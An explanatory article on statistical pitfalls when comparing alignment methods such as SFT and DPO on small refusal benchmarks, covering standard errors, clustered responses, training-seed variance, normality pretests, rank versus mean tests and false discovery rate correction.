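# Statistical errors when alignment methods are compared on small benchmarks

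## What a small benchmark can say about two alignment methods

An alignment method is a procedure that changes a language model's behaviour towards intended values or instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Steering shifts the model's internal activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. Researchers usually compare methods by scoring the models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring procedure. In alignment research the benchmark often has only a few dozen prompts. At that size, chance alone can produce a large gap between two methods' scores, and the choice of statistical analysis can determine which method appears better.

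### A typical comparison

A team that wants a model to refuse harmful requests might train one copy with SFT and another with DPO. It could then give both copies the same 50 harmful prompts, collect five responses per prompt from each, and compare the two refusal rates.

The numbers are realistic. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that commonly used safety datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and cite studies that cut them to 50 or even 40. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on training models to be both safe and helpful, includes a robustness check with nearly the same design, using 50 prompts, five responses to each, and one training run per model.

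The score can come from a fixed rule, such as a search for refusal phrases, or from a judge model, a second language model that reads and labels each response. The researcher can also skip generation and use the probability that the model gives to a particular answer token. Judge models sometimes label the same response differently. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two judge models' labels for the same responses to harmful prompts matched 89.1% of the time.

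### Prompts, responses and training runs

If the team reran its study from scratch, the prompts, sampled responses and trained models would all differ by chance.

The first source of error is the choice of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Both models answer deterministically, so a rerun would give exactly the same scores. B's lead still means very little, because a different set of 100 equally good questions would typically change a score by about five points, and rerunning the same questions can't reveal that variation.

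Responses vary because language models normally choose their words partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how much. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once, through a mix of temperature changes and chance. With temperature held at 1.0, the share was 12.6% to 23.6%. Even at temperature zero, about 5% to 12% of prompts changed label, which Larsen attributes to floating-point arithmetic on the hardware and noise in the judge.

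Training also varies with the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models five times, changing only the seed, and scored them on a refusal benchmark of 440 prompts. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from response sampling, which adds its own randomness when the temperature is above zero.

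A cleaner example comes from outside alignment. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one recipe three times and tested each run on 1,000 Greek reasoning items with deterministic decoding. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had already spent weeks explaining smaller differences between recipes, and had built five new training corpora in response. The three runs show that such a collapse happens, but they are too few to tell whether it is common.

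Other recipes vary less from seed to seed. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of models that describe internal activations in words, DPO beat SFT on one score by an average of 0.089 across five seeds, and the standard deviation of that gain was only 0.010. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports seed-to-seed standard deviations in an agreement score from 0.012 to 0.076 across models and training paths, with DPO the least variable. Training noise therefore has to be measured for each recipe, but few teams measure it because retraining takes so many resources. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that most of its results rest on a single model because retraining takes far more resources than running extra test episodes. The *SHARD* researchers also lacked the resources to retrain, and they acknowledge that resampling responses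 is no substitute.

### What the study wants to know

Which of these variations matter depends on the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, took the idea of an estimand from guidelines for clinical trials. They ask evaluators to decide on the metric, the population it refers to, how to obtain the data and how to combine the scores before choosing a formula.

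The team with the refusal benchmark could choose among at least three quantities to estimate. It may want the difference in refusal rate on exactly these 50 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls this kind of performance benchmark accuracy, and the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty to it. The team may instead want the difference on all harmful requests of a similar kind, which corresponds to what the report calls generalized accuracy. That estimate is less certain, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Or the team may want to know whether DPO beats SFT as a recipe for whoever trains the next model, in which case variation between training runs adds uncertainty too. The claim that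 "DPO refuses more often than SFT" is about the recipe, and one trained model per method is weak evidence for it.

Suppose the team collects one response per prompt, and the SFT model refuses 25 of the 50 prompts while the DPO model refuses 30. The estimand, which is the quantity the team wants to estimate, is the difference in refusal rate between these two trained models on similar requests.

| Term | Meaning | In the refusal benchmark |
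|---|---|---|
| Effect size | How large the difference is, in raw or standardised units | 60% minus 50%, or 10 percentage points |
| Standard error | How much an estimate would typically vary over repeated studies | About 10 points for the difference |
| 95% confidence interval | A range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies | From −9 to +29 points |
| p-value | The chance of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero | About 0.31 |
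| Type I error rate | How often a test reports a difference when none exists | With a threshold of p < 0.05, about 1 in 20 comparisons of equally cautious models |
| Power | How often a test detects a difference of a given size that does exist | About 17% if the true difference is 10 points |

These figures are calculated as if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Both models answered the same prompts, and a paired standard error, which takes this into account, is usually smaller.

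Published charts often don't clearly distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals. Arawjo (2026) finds in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they nearly always extend them one standard error each way. Such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide.

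### How little 50 prompts can detect

For a score that is either pass or fail, the standard error of the pass rate p over n prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50 prompts and a pass rate of 50% that gives

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50} \approx 0.071,$$

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from 36% to 64%. (The factor 1.96 assumes a bell-shaped distribution of estimates, an assumption that becomes shaky on small benchmarks.) More prompts help slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. Beyer and colleagues work through the case of 150 prompts with 75 successes and still get an interval from about 42% to 58%.

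The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both contribute error. Two independent standard errors of 7.1 points combine to $\sqrt{7.1^2 + 7.1^2} \approx 10$ points. To reach p < 0.05, the observed gap must be nearly 20 points, or ten prompts out of 50. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be about 28 points, such as 36% refusals against 64%. Researchers comparing two reasonable alignment methods can rarely count on a gap that large.

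Low power also tends to make significant differences look larger than they are. Suppose the true difference is 10 points. Only observed gaps of almost 20 points or more count as significant, so every significant result in the right direction is about double the true difference or more. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers going back to 1981, lists among the field's long-standing worries that small samples lower power and exaggerate the effects researchers do detect.

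Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, even under favourable assumptions (paired analysis and no randomness in the responses).

### Why 250 responses are not 250 observations

The team in the original example has 50 prompts and five responses to each, so 250 scored responses per model. Using n = 250 in the formula would be a mistake, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. If a model refuses a request for bomb-making instructions once, it will probably refuse it the next four times, and the team learns very little about other requests from those four refusals.

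Miller makes this precise by splitting the score on each prompt into two parts: the average the model would reach on that prompt over endless repetition, x, and a random remainder with variance σ². With n prompts and K responses to each, the standard error of the overall score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}.$$

K divides only the random remainder. The differences between prompts, Var(x), shrink only as n grows.

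Miller's example assumes pass-or-fail scores and prompts whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives Var(x) = 1/12 and an average σ² of 1/6. For 50 prompts, the standard error is then 7.1 points with one response per prompt, 4.8 points with five, and 4.1 points with infinitely many. A score read directly from token probabilities also has a standard error of 4.1 points, because sampling adds no randomness to it. An analyst who treats the 250 responses as independent gets $\sqrt{0.25/250}$, or 3.2 points, which is lower than any number of responses to those 50 prompts could achieve. On these assumptions, the 250 responses give the same precision as about 107 independent ones.

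Extra responses help more in some cases than in others. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, five responses give no more information than one. But in paired comparisons of two models on many capability benchmarks, Wang found that the noise from sampling responses was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over several responses made the comparison much more sensitive. Repeated sampling is therefore good practice as long as the analysis still uses the number of prompts as the sample size.

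The same logic applies to training runs. Every response from the DPO model comes from one training run, so the team has only one observation per method for judging which recipe is better, however many prompts it adds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need more runs than they had the resources for. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between their runs, detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power takes about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40.

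### How often researchers test at all

Most benchmark papers include none of this arithmetic. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading machine learning and language conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A paper needed only an error bar to count toward the 16%, so the share with a significance test may be lower. The papers presented new benchmarks, and only 8.1% of them concerned alignment, so the survey is indirect evidence about studies that compare alignment methods. A single primary reviewer coded most papers, and when two people coded the same paper, their agreement across the questionnaire was moderate. Still, the error would have to be large for the true share to be a majority.

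Official guidance has begun to appear. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends running several trials per item, doing a power analysis where possible, and reporting results with standard errors or intervals. But it mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing and measurements of how models tend to behave, so researchers who compare alignment methods mostly have to find their statistical methods elsewhere.

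Three borrowed practices are common. The first is a normality pretest, in which the analyst checks whether the scores follow a bell curve, usually with the Shapiro-Wilk test, and uses the result to choose the main test to run on the same data. The second is to test every prompt separately and then correct for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The third is to convert each answer probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and report the gap between methods as Cohen's d, a difference between means divided by a standard deviation.

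The usual replacements are paired designs, mixed models and bootstrap intervals. A paired design analyses the difference between two methods on each shared prompt. A mixed model is a regression that estimates a fixed effect for each method and treats prompts, clusters of related prompts or training runs as random draws from a larger population. A bootstrap interval is calculated by resampling the observed data with replacement many times and recording how much the result varies.

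## Testing for normality before choosing the main test

The t-test, the usual way to compare two averages, assumes that scores come from a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Benchmark scores often look far from normal. Many researchers therefore test the scores for normality first, then use the result to choose between the t-test and a test that uses only the ranks of the scores.

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested for normality before choosing their main test in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, a study of whether harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe. They trained 264 variants of four open models, using methods that adjust only a small set of parameters, and scored the variants' responses to 330 harmful prompts. They ran a Shapiro-Wilk test before each analysis. It rejected normality for every dataset, so they used rank tests throughout.

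Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, compared seven ways of prompting a model to summarise a scientific abstract. Eight abstracts and six models gave 48 summaries per prompting method. Their rule was to use a paired t-test where the differences from the baseline prompt passed a Shapiro-Wilk test, and a rank test where they didn't. Of the 60 sets of differences they tested, 28 failed. If all 60 had come from normal distributions, a pretest at the 5% level would have flagged about three. They used the rank test for all 60 because almost half had failed and because 48 is a small sample, though they knew the sample size before running any pretest.

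### The two-stage procedure

In its standard form, the procedure goes like this:

1. The analyst collects the scores. If both methods answered the same prompts, the analyst may work with the difference on each prompt.
2. The analyst runs a Shapiro-Wilk test, which compares the sorted scores with the pattern a normal distribution would produce.
3. If the p-value is above the pretest level, usually 0.05, the analyst runs a t-test.
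4. If it is below that level, the analyst runs a rank test. For two separate groups this is the Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. For differences on shared prompts it is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.
5. The analyst reports the p-value of the main test as if there had been no first stage.

For two separate groups x and y, the t-test divides the difference in means by its standard error:

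$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{1/n_x + 1/n_y}},$$

where s is a standard deviation estimated from both groups together. The Mann-Whitney test pairs every score in one group with every score in the other and counts how often the first is higher.

A p-value above 0.05 in step 3 doesn't show that the data are normal, only that the pretest found too little evidence against normality. *Testing for normality in regression models* (Midway and White, 2025) reports simulations in which samples from a strongly skewed distribution passed Shapiro-Wilk 39% of the time with 10 scores, 7% with 20 and never with 50. Samples from a bell curve cut off at both ends passed 96%, 93% and 75% of the time at the same sizes. So the pretest misses many violations in small samples, where they matter most. It finds them easily in large samples, but the t-test needs normality less there, because averages of many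 scores are close to normal even when the individual scores aren't.

For some benchmarks, the scoring method makes it clear before data collection that the scores won't be normally distributed. If each prompt gets one response, scored as refusal or compliance, every score is 0 or 1. Averaging five responses per prompt still allows only six possible values.

### What pretesting does to the error rate

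A more serious worry is that choosing a test after looking at the data changes how often the test is wrong. Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, measured this by simulation. They drew two groups of 10 to 50 scores each from the same distribution, so every significant difference was an error. The distribution was normal, uniform (flat between 0 and 1) or exponential (many small values and a long tail of large ones).

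The pretest had two versions, each tried at significance levels from 0.005 to 0.10. In the first, each group had to pass its own Shapiro-Wilk test. In the second, the pooled residuals (each score minus its group's mean) had to pass a single Shapiro-Wilk test.

For each setting, they drew pairs of groups until 10,000 had passed the normality pretest, and ran t-tests on those pairs at the 5% level. They then collected 10,000 pairs that had failed, and ran Mann-Whitney tests on those. Finally, they applied the complete procedure to 100,000 pairs, whether they passed or failed. The table gives the Type I error rates for exponential data with a pretest level of 0.10.

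| | 10 per group | 20 per group | 30 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test, no pretest | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| t-test, both groups passed separately | 9.1% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| t-test, pooled residuals passed | 12.2% | 39.8% | 70.9% |
| Complete procedure, separate pretests | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Complete procedure, pooled residuals | 5.3% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

Among exponential samples that passed the normality pretest, the t-test's error rate was far above 5% and rose with sample size. A stricter pretest level of 0.005 lowered the error rates, but at 30 per group they were still 10.8% and 34.7%. Without a pretest, the t-test performed well on the same distribution.

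The Mann-Whitney rank test also had problems. With 10 uniform scores per group, a separate pretest on each group and a pretest level of 0.005, its error rate was 23.3% among the pairs that failed the pretest. Rochon and colleagues explain that usually only one group in such a pair looks unusual enough to fail, so the rank test compares an unusual group with an ordinary one and finds a difference.

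Yet the complete procedure stayed between 4.7% and 5.6% for all three distributions, both versions of the pretest and every sample size.

### How both results can be true

The law of total probability connects the two sets of numbers:

$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{error} \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(\text{error} \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail}).$$

A high error rate among samples that pass the normality test has little effect on the overall error rate if almost none pass. For exponential data with 30 scores per group and pooled residuals, the error rate was 70.9% after a pass, 4.7% after a failure and 4.8% overall, which implies that about 0.15% of sample pairs passed. Out of 100,000 pairs, about 150 would pass and produce 106 errors, while the other 99,850 would fail and produce about 4,693, for a total of 4,799 errors, or 4.8%. The estimated share is very rough because of simulation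 noise, but the true share is unlikely to be above 1%.

Normal data show the opposite pattern. With 20 scores per group and separate pretests at the 5% level, both groups pass with probability 0.95², or about 90%. The error rate was 5.0% when both groups passed and 6.3% otherwise, so the formula gives an overall rate of 0.9025 × 5.0% + 0.0975 × 6.3% ≈ 5.1%. The simulation of the complete procedure also gave 5.1%.

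The errors after a pass come from selection. Rochon and colleagues point out that the pretest only selects exponential samples that happen to look normal, and these aren't representative. When each sample is pretested separately, an exponential sample passes if it lacks the usual long tail of large values, which makes its standard deviation too small for its mean. The mean of an exponential sample is independent of the sample's shape, so the means of passing samples vary as much as ever. The numerator of the t statistic therefore keeps its usual spread while the denominator shrinks. If the standard deviation comes out 30% too low, a nominal 5% test rejects about 17% of the time.

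Pretesting the pooled residuals works even worse. Rochon and colleagues suggest that this is because the single pretest has twice as many scores and so more power. Exponential scores also have a sharp edge at zero, which Shapiro-Wilk can easily detect, and this is likely another reason. When the two sample means differ by chance, subtracting them moves the two edges to different places, which blurs the edge in the pooled residuals. Pairs with different means would then be more likely to pass, and those are the pairs on which the t-test makes an error. Uniform scores have sharp edges too, and their error rate after a pass also rose with pooled residuals, to 52.9% with 50 scores per group. With separate pretests it stayed below 5%.

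### Which error rate matters

Critics of pretesting have mostly relied on the main test's error rates after a sample passes or fails the pretest. García-Pérez (2012), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, concludes that testing assumptions first severely affects both Type I errors and missed differences, and that nothing suggests a two-stage approach is adequate. He adds that looking at a plot instead of running a formal test doesn't help, since the choice of main test still depends on the data and nobody can calculate the resulting error rate.

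The results for the complete procedure, pretest and main test together, don't justify calling the problem with normality pretests "severe". Rochon and colleagues point out that the earlier studies they reviewed hadn't measured the error rate of the whole procedure, and that error rates calculated only from samples that pass the pretest apply to a researcher who keeps sampling until the data look normal. They call pretesting formally incorrect, but say the strongest practical objection to it is that it is unnecessary.

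Still, benchmark researchers can do something close to sampling until a pass. A team may have several metrics, judge models or subsets of prompts to choose from. If it reports only the ones that pass Shapiro-Wilk, on the grounds that the t-test is valid there, the relevant error rates are those after a pass. The reassuring overall figure holds only if the team reports every comparison, including those that fail the normality test.

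### When a pretest improves the choice

A pretest could even be useful if it picked the better test for each dataset. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, review the arguments and give an example of a pretest that does this. They simulated groups of 20 and 30 scores and compared three strategies: always using Welch's t-test, always using Mann-Whitney, and choosing between them with a Shapiro-Wilk test on the pooled residuals. Welch's t-test doesn't assume equal variances. It estimates each group's variance separately, so the standard error is $\sqrt{s_x^2/n_x + s_y^2/n_y}$.

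The table shows the power of each strategy when the true means were 1 and 2, and the Type I error rate of the two-stage procedure.

| Distribution | Welch | Mann-Whitney | Two-stage | Two-stage Type I error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.2% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 5.1% |
| Heavy tails (t with 3 degrees of freedom) | 58.7% | 74.2% | 73.0% | 5.2% |
| Exponential | 66.1% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 4.8% |
| Mildly skewed (skew normal) | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.7% | 5.3% |

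On mildly skewed data, the two-stage procedure outperformed both of its component tests, but only by half a point over Mann-Whitney and with slightly more false positives. Heavy-tailed data are a better argument for pretesting, because the t-test loses a lot of power on them and the pretest usually detects the non-normality.

The exponential case is the best argument against pretesting. The pretest nearly always detects that these data are not normal, but the t-test is still the better test for them, so following the pretest lowers power by almost 15 points. Rochon and colleagues also found that, with 30 exponential scores per group and a twofold difference in means, the t-test detected the difference 72% of the time and the two-stage procedure about 61%.

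Shamsudheen and Hennig draw a general lesson from this. A useful check has to separate violations that mislead the main test from violations that don't, whereas a normality test only separates normal from non-normal. Pretesting pays when three conditions hold together:

- Each main test is better than the other on some of the data a researcher may meet.
- The pretest fails mostly on the data for which the rank test is better.
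- Passing or failing has little connection with whether the main test errs on that particular sample.

Suppose 90% of a team's datasets are normal and 10% have heavy tails. On the power figures above, always using Welch or always using Mann-Whitney gives an average power of 89%, and pretesting gives 90%. If the other 10% are exponential instead, always using Welch gives 90% and pretesting gives 88%. Whether pretesting helps therefore depends on the kind of non-normal data, and a team that knows roughly what kind to expect could often choose a test without a pretest.

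Midway and White defend pretesting on different grounds, arguing that doing it wrongly rarely matters. The normality assumption applies to residuals, but 90% of 50 sampled biology papers and 70% of 50 sampled ecology papers from 2022 had tested the raw data. This can mislead, because two groups with very different means form two humps when pooled, even if each group is normal. In 36 simulated scenarios with equal spread in both groups, the mistake had little effect. The average power of the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test differed by less than two percentage points, whatever the pretest on raw data found.

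Their Type I error rates look inconsistent with those of Rochon and colleagues. Among non-normal samples that passed the pretest, the t-test's Type I error rate was only 4.9% to 5.4% in most settings. This is probably because they pooled the raw scores for the pretest. If two methods have the same distribution of scores, chance alone determines which scores are labelled "method A" and which "method B", so a pretest that ignores the labels can't favour samples in which one method happened to get the high scores. The technically correct pretest subtracts each group's mean first, which uses the labels and so removes this protection.

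Midway and White recommend testing residuals for normality, because switching to Mann-Whitney after a failed test raised power by about 3 percentage points for normal and skewed data. For normal data, at least, part of that gain probably comes from a higher Type I error rate, since a test that rejects too often when there is no difference will also detect more real differences. Rochon and colleagues found that when normal samples failed a residual pretest at the 5% level, Mann-Whitney's Type I error rate was 6.4% to 8.5%.

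### Means and ranks can disagree

Two alignment methods can differ in their mean scores but not in their ranks, or the reverse, so the choice of test also determines which difference is tested. Most of these simulations leave this out because, when there was no true difference, they drew both groups from the same distribution, which makes the means and the ranks equal.

The t-test's null hypothesis is that the two means are equal, while the Mann-Whitney test's is that the two distributions are equal. The Mann-Whitney test mainly detects whether a random score from one group tends to be higher than one from the other. If one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, both tests will show the same group scoring higher given enough data, but otherwise they may not.

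Suppose a judge model rates harmfulness from 1 to 10 on 50 prompts. Method A gets a 2 on every prompt. Method B gets a 1 on 40 prompts and a 10 on the other ten.

- **Means:** A averages 2.0 and B averages 2.8, so B is more harmful on average. Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.13.
- **Ranks:** In 80% of all possible pairings, B's score is the lower one. Mann-Whitney gives p < 0.0001, in favour of B.

An analyst who pretests these scores will find that they aren't normal, switch to the rank test and report that B is significantly less harmful. That conclusion is wrong if the team cares about the ten bad responses. The rank test's result is valid, but the test doesn't compare mean scores, which is what the team wanted to know about.

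The signed-rank test for shared prompts has the same weakness. It ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones, so it tests the mean only if the differences are symmetric. Taraghi and colleagues report that safety fell by 2.58 points on average across their fine-tuned models, and that a signed-rank test found no significant change. These results describe different quantities, because a few large drops can pull down an average while barely affecting the ranks. Some of their methods caused large drops in one of the four models, Mistral. The non-significant result is therefore weak evidence about whether the average fell.

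Refusal scores are an exception when every score is 0 or 1. The chance that A's score is higher minus the chance that B's is higher then equals the difference between their refusal rates, so both tests measure the same thing and there is even less reason to run a pretest.

### When a method changes the spread of scores

Alignment methods can also change how much scores vary. In Taraghi and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the change in safety was 9.85 points after SFT and 3.45 after DPO, while the average changes differed by less than two points.

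One common cause is a ceiling effect, in which scores cluster near the highest possible value, or a floor effect, in which they cluster near the lowest. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model in that study already had a perfect safety score in five of eleven hazard categories, so no method could raise its score there. Near a limit, scores usually vary less and become more skewed. If one method is near the ceiling on most prompts and another isn't, their scores will differ in spread and shape as well as in level.

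When data are skewed and variances are unequal, a rank test can give badly misleading results for a team that wants to compare means. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, cite an example in their review of earlier work. For two log-normal distributions (strongly skewed, with a long right tail) with unequal variances, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test had a Type I error rate of 0.491, compared with 0.083 for Welch's test. When the variances were equal, the two tests performed about equally well.

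Šimkovic and Träuble took these figures from Zimmerman's *Two separate effects of variance heterogeneity on the validity and power* (2006), not from their own simulations. Their review doesn't give the sample sizes or the ratio of the variances, both of which affect the result. It also describes 0.083 as the upper end of the range for Welch's test. The 0.491 is therefore an example of how wrong the rank test can be, and doesn't indicate what happens on a typical benchmark.

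A calculation shows that a number of that size is not due to chance. Suppose two log-normal distributions both have a mean of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.53 and 1.31. The wider one has a longer tail, so most of its values must be lower to keep the mean at 1. Its median is 0.61, and the other's is 0.88. A random score from the narrower distribution is higher than one from the wider distribution about 63% of the time. With 50 scores per group, the Mann-Whitney test would be significant in roughly 60% of repeated studies, although the means are identical.

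These results are errors only if the question is about means. The distributions do differ in rank, and the rank test would be more likely to detect this on a larger benchmark. Welch's test does better on the means, but its error rate of 0.083 is still two-thirds higher than intended, so allowing for unequal variances doesn't remove the effect of skew.

A normality pretest makes this situation worse because it leads analysts to use the rank test on skewed samples, which are the ones that fail. In Midway and White's simulations, the Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality for 93% of log-normal samples of size 20 and all those of size 50. If nearly every sample fails, the full procedure has about the same error rate as the rank test. In Zimmerman's example, following the pretest would raise the error rate from 8% to nearly 50% for an analyst who wanted to compare means.

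Rochon and colleagues couldn't have seen this, because their two groups always had the same variance when there was no true difference between them. A t-test on ranks doesn't solve the problem either. In *Heterogeneity of variance and biased hypothesis tests*, Zimmerman (2013) ran t-tests on raw scores and on ranks, with normal and ten non-normal distributions. When variances were unequal, both versions sometimes became less likely to detect a difference between the means as that difference grew.

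Rank tests can be a good choice near a ceiling. In simulations, Šimkovic and Träuble found that rank tests did best on discrete data, which include scores averaged over a few responses. For some continuous scores between 0 and 1, converting the scores to log-odds before running a standard test worked better.

### Choosing a test without a pretest

A normality pretest does harm when a team wants to compare means but switches to a rank test because the scores are skewed, especially if the two methods' scores also differ in spread. It also does harm when researchers keep only the data that pass. But the evidence doesn't show that the pretest generally ruins an analysis. If the two methods' scores have similar shapes and spreads, and the team reports every comparison, the pretest is mostly unnecessary.

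It is better to decide before seeing the results whether the study is about the average score or about which method usually scores higher. For averages from two separate groups, Welch's test is a reasonable default, though strong skew on a small benchmark can still push its error rate above 5%. If the question is which method usually scores higher, a rank test is suitable whether or not the data are normal. Rochon and colleagues recommend a rank test whenever the t-test is doubtful, but that advice is safe only if a difference in ranks would answer the study's question. Anyone who needs to know in advance how the scores are distributed can look at earlier studies or run a small pilot on other prompts.

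The t-test and the signed-rank test both assume independence, so choosing between them doesn't help when scores depend on each other. Shapiro-Wilk doesn't check for this dependence. Jaaouine and King's 48 differences came from only eight abstracts, each summarised by six models, so they probably carry less information than 48 independent ones.

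## Testing every prompt separately with false discovery rate correction

A team that doesn't want to assume anything about how scores vary across a benchmark can analyse each prompt separately. It compares the two methods' responses to each prompt and reports the number of prompts on which they differ, such as "DPO and SFT differ on 9 of 40 prompts."

Forty tests at the 5% level can produce about two false positives on average even if the methods are identical, so the team needs a correction. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) ran 72 tests of fine-tuned models against their base models, one for each combination of model, training set, benchmark and seed. Five had p < 0.05, and chance alone would give 3.6 on average.

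### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The oldest corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of any false positive across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 40 prompts would need p ≤ 0.05/40 = 0.00125. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is less strict. If a procedure declares R results significant and V of them are false positives, the FDR is the expected value of V/R, where V/R counts as zero when R is zero.

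Applied to prompts, their procedure has four steps:

1. For each of m prompts, the analyst tests whether the two methods differ. For pass-or-fail responses the usual choice is Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a split at least as uneven would occur if someone dealt out the method labels at random.
2. The analyst sorts the p-values from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(m)}$.
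3. The analyst finds the largest k for which $p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}q$, where q is the highest acceptable FDR, usually 0.05.
4. The k prompts with the smallest p-values count as significant. If no k qualifies, none do.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two heart-attack treatments that involved 15 comparisons. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. Without correction, nine of the 15 results would be significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/15 = 0.0033, which leaves three. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also keeps the fourth, a reduction in deaths, because its p-value is below 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.0133. The fifth p-value exceeds its threshold of 0.0167, and all the later ones exceed theirs.

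A p-value of 0.0095 passed only because three smaller ones ranked ahead of it. Whether one prompt counts as significant therefore depends partly on the results for the other prompts.

For independent tests, Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR is at most $q\,m_0/m$, where $m_0$ is the number of prompts on which the methods truly don't differ. The FDR is an average over repeated studies, so any particular list can contain a larger share of false discoveries. If the methods don't differ on any prompt, every discovery is false, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate and the chance of reporting even one prompt is at most 5%.

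### When the tests depend on each other

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended the proof to one kind of dependence. Roughly, a higher test statistic on a prompt with no true difference must never make high statistics on the other prompts less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics meet this condition if no correlation is negative. The proof also covers tests like Fisher's exact test, whose p-values can take only a few values.

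For any other dependence, they replace q with

$$\frac{q}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}.$$

With 40 prompts the sum is about 4.28, so a 5% target becomes 1.17%. If only one prompt is significant, its p-value must be at most 0.00029, compared with 0.00125 under the original procedure.

The version a team needs depends on what it repeats. If it compares two particular trained models and samples each response separately, the chance errors on different prompts are independent, and the original procedure is enough. This holds even if some prompts are near copies of each other, because their true differences are probably similar but the errors in measuring those differences are still independent.

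The tests become dependent if the team trains several models per method and counts training runs instead of responses as its samples. A run that happens to produce an unusually cautious model will shift the answers to many prompts at once. The condition under which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is proven to control the false discovery rate may then not hold for two-sided tests, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli version is the safe choice. Neither version makes up for having only one run per method.

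### What five responses per prompt can detect

Suppose the team has 40 prompts and five pass-or-fail responses from each method to each prompt. The most extreme result on a prompt is that one method refuses all five times and the other never does. Ten responses can be divided into two groups of five in $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways, and two of these put all the refusals in one group. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252 = 0.0079.

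For a prompt to be the only significant one, its p-value must be at most 0.00125. Even complete separation between the models on a prompt doesn't give a p-value that low, so a single such prompt can't be significant, whatever the models' true behaviour. The table shows how many prompts must have a given result, or a stronger one, for any of them to be significant.

| Refusals out of five | Two-sided Fisher p | Prompts needed, Benjamini-Hochberg | Prompts needed, Benjamini-Yekutieli |
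|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 0 | 0.0079 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 against 1, or 4 against 0 | 0.048 | 39 | Impossible |
| 4 against 1 | 0.21 | Impossible | Impossible |

No prompt can be significant unless at least seven prompts separate completely or nearly every prompt on the benchmark shows a split of at least 5 against 1 or 4 against 0. If only six separate completely and the second condition isn't met, the team has to report that no prompts differ.

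Complete separation is also rare. Even if one method refuses a prompt 90% of the time and the other 10%, the chance that five responses from each separate completely is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Half of the benchmark's prompts would need a difference that large to produce seven separated prompts on average.

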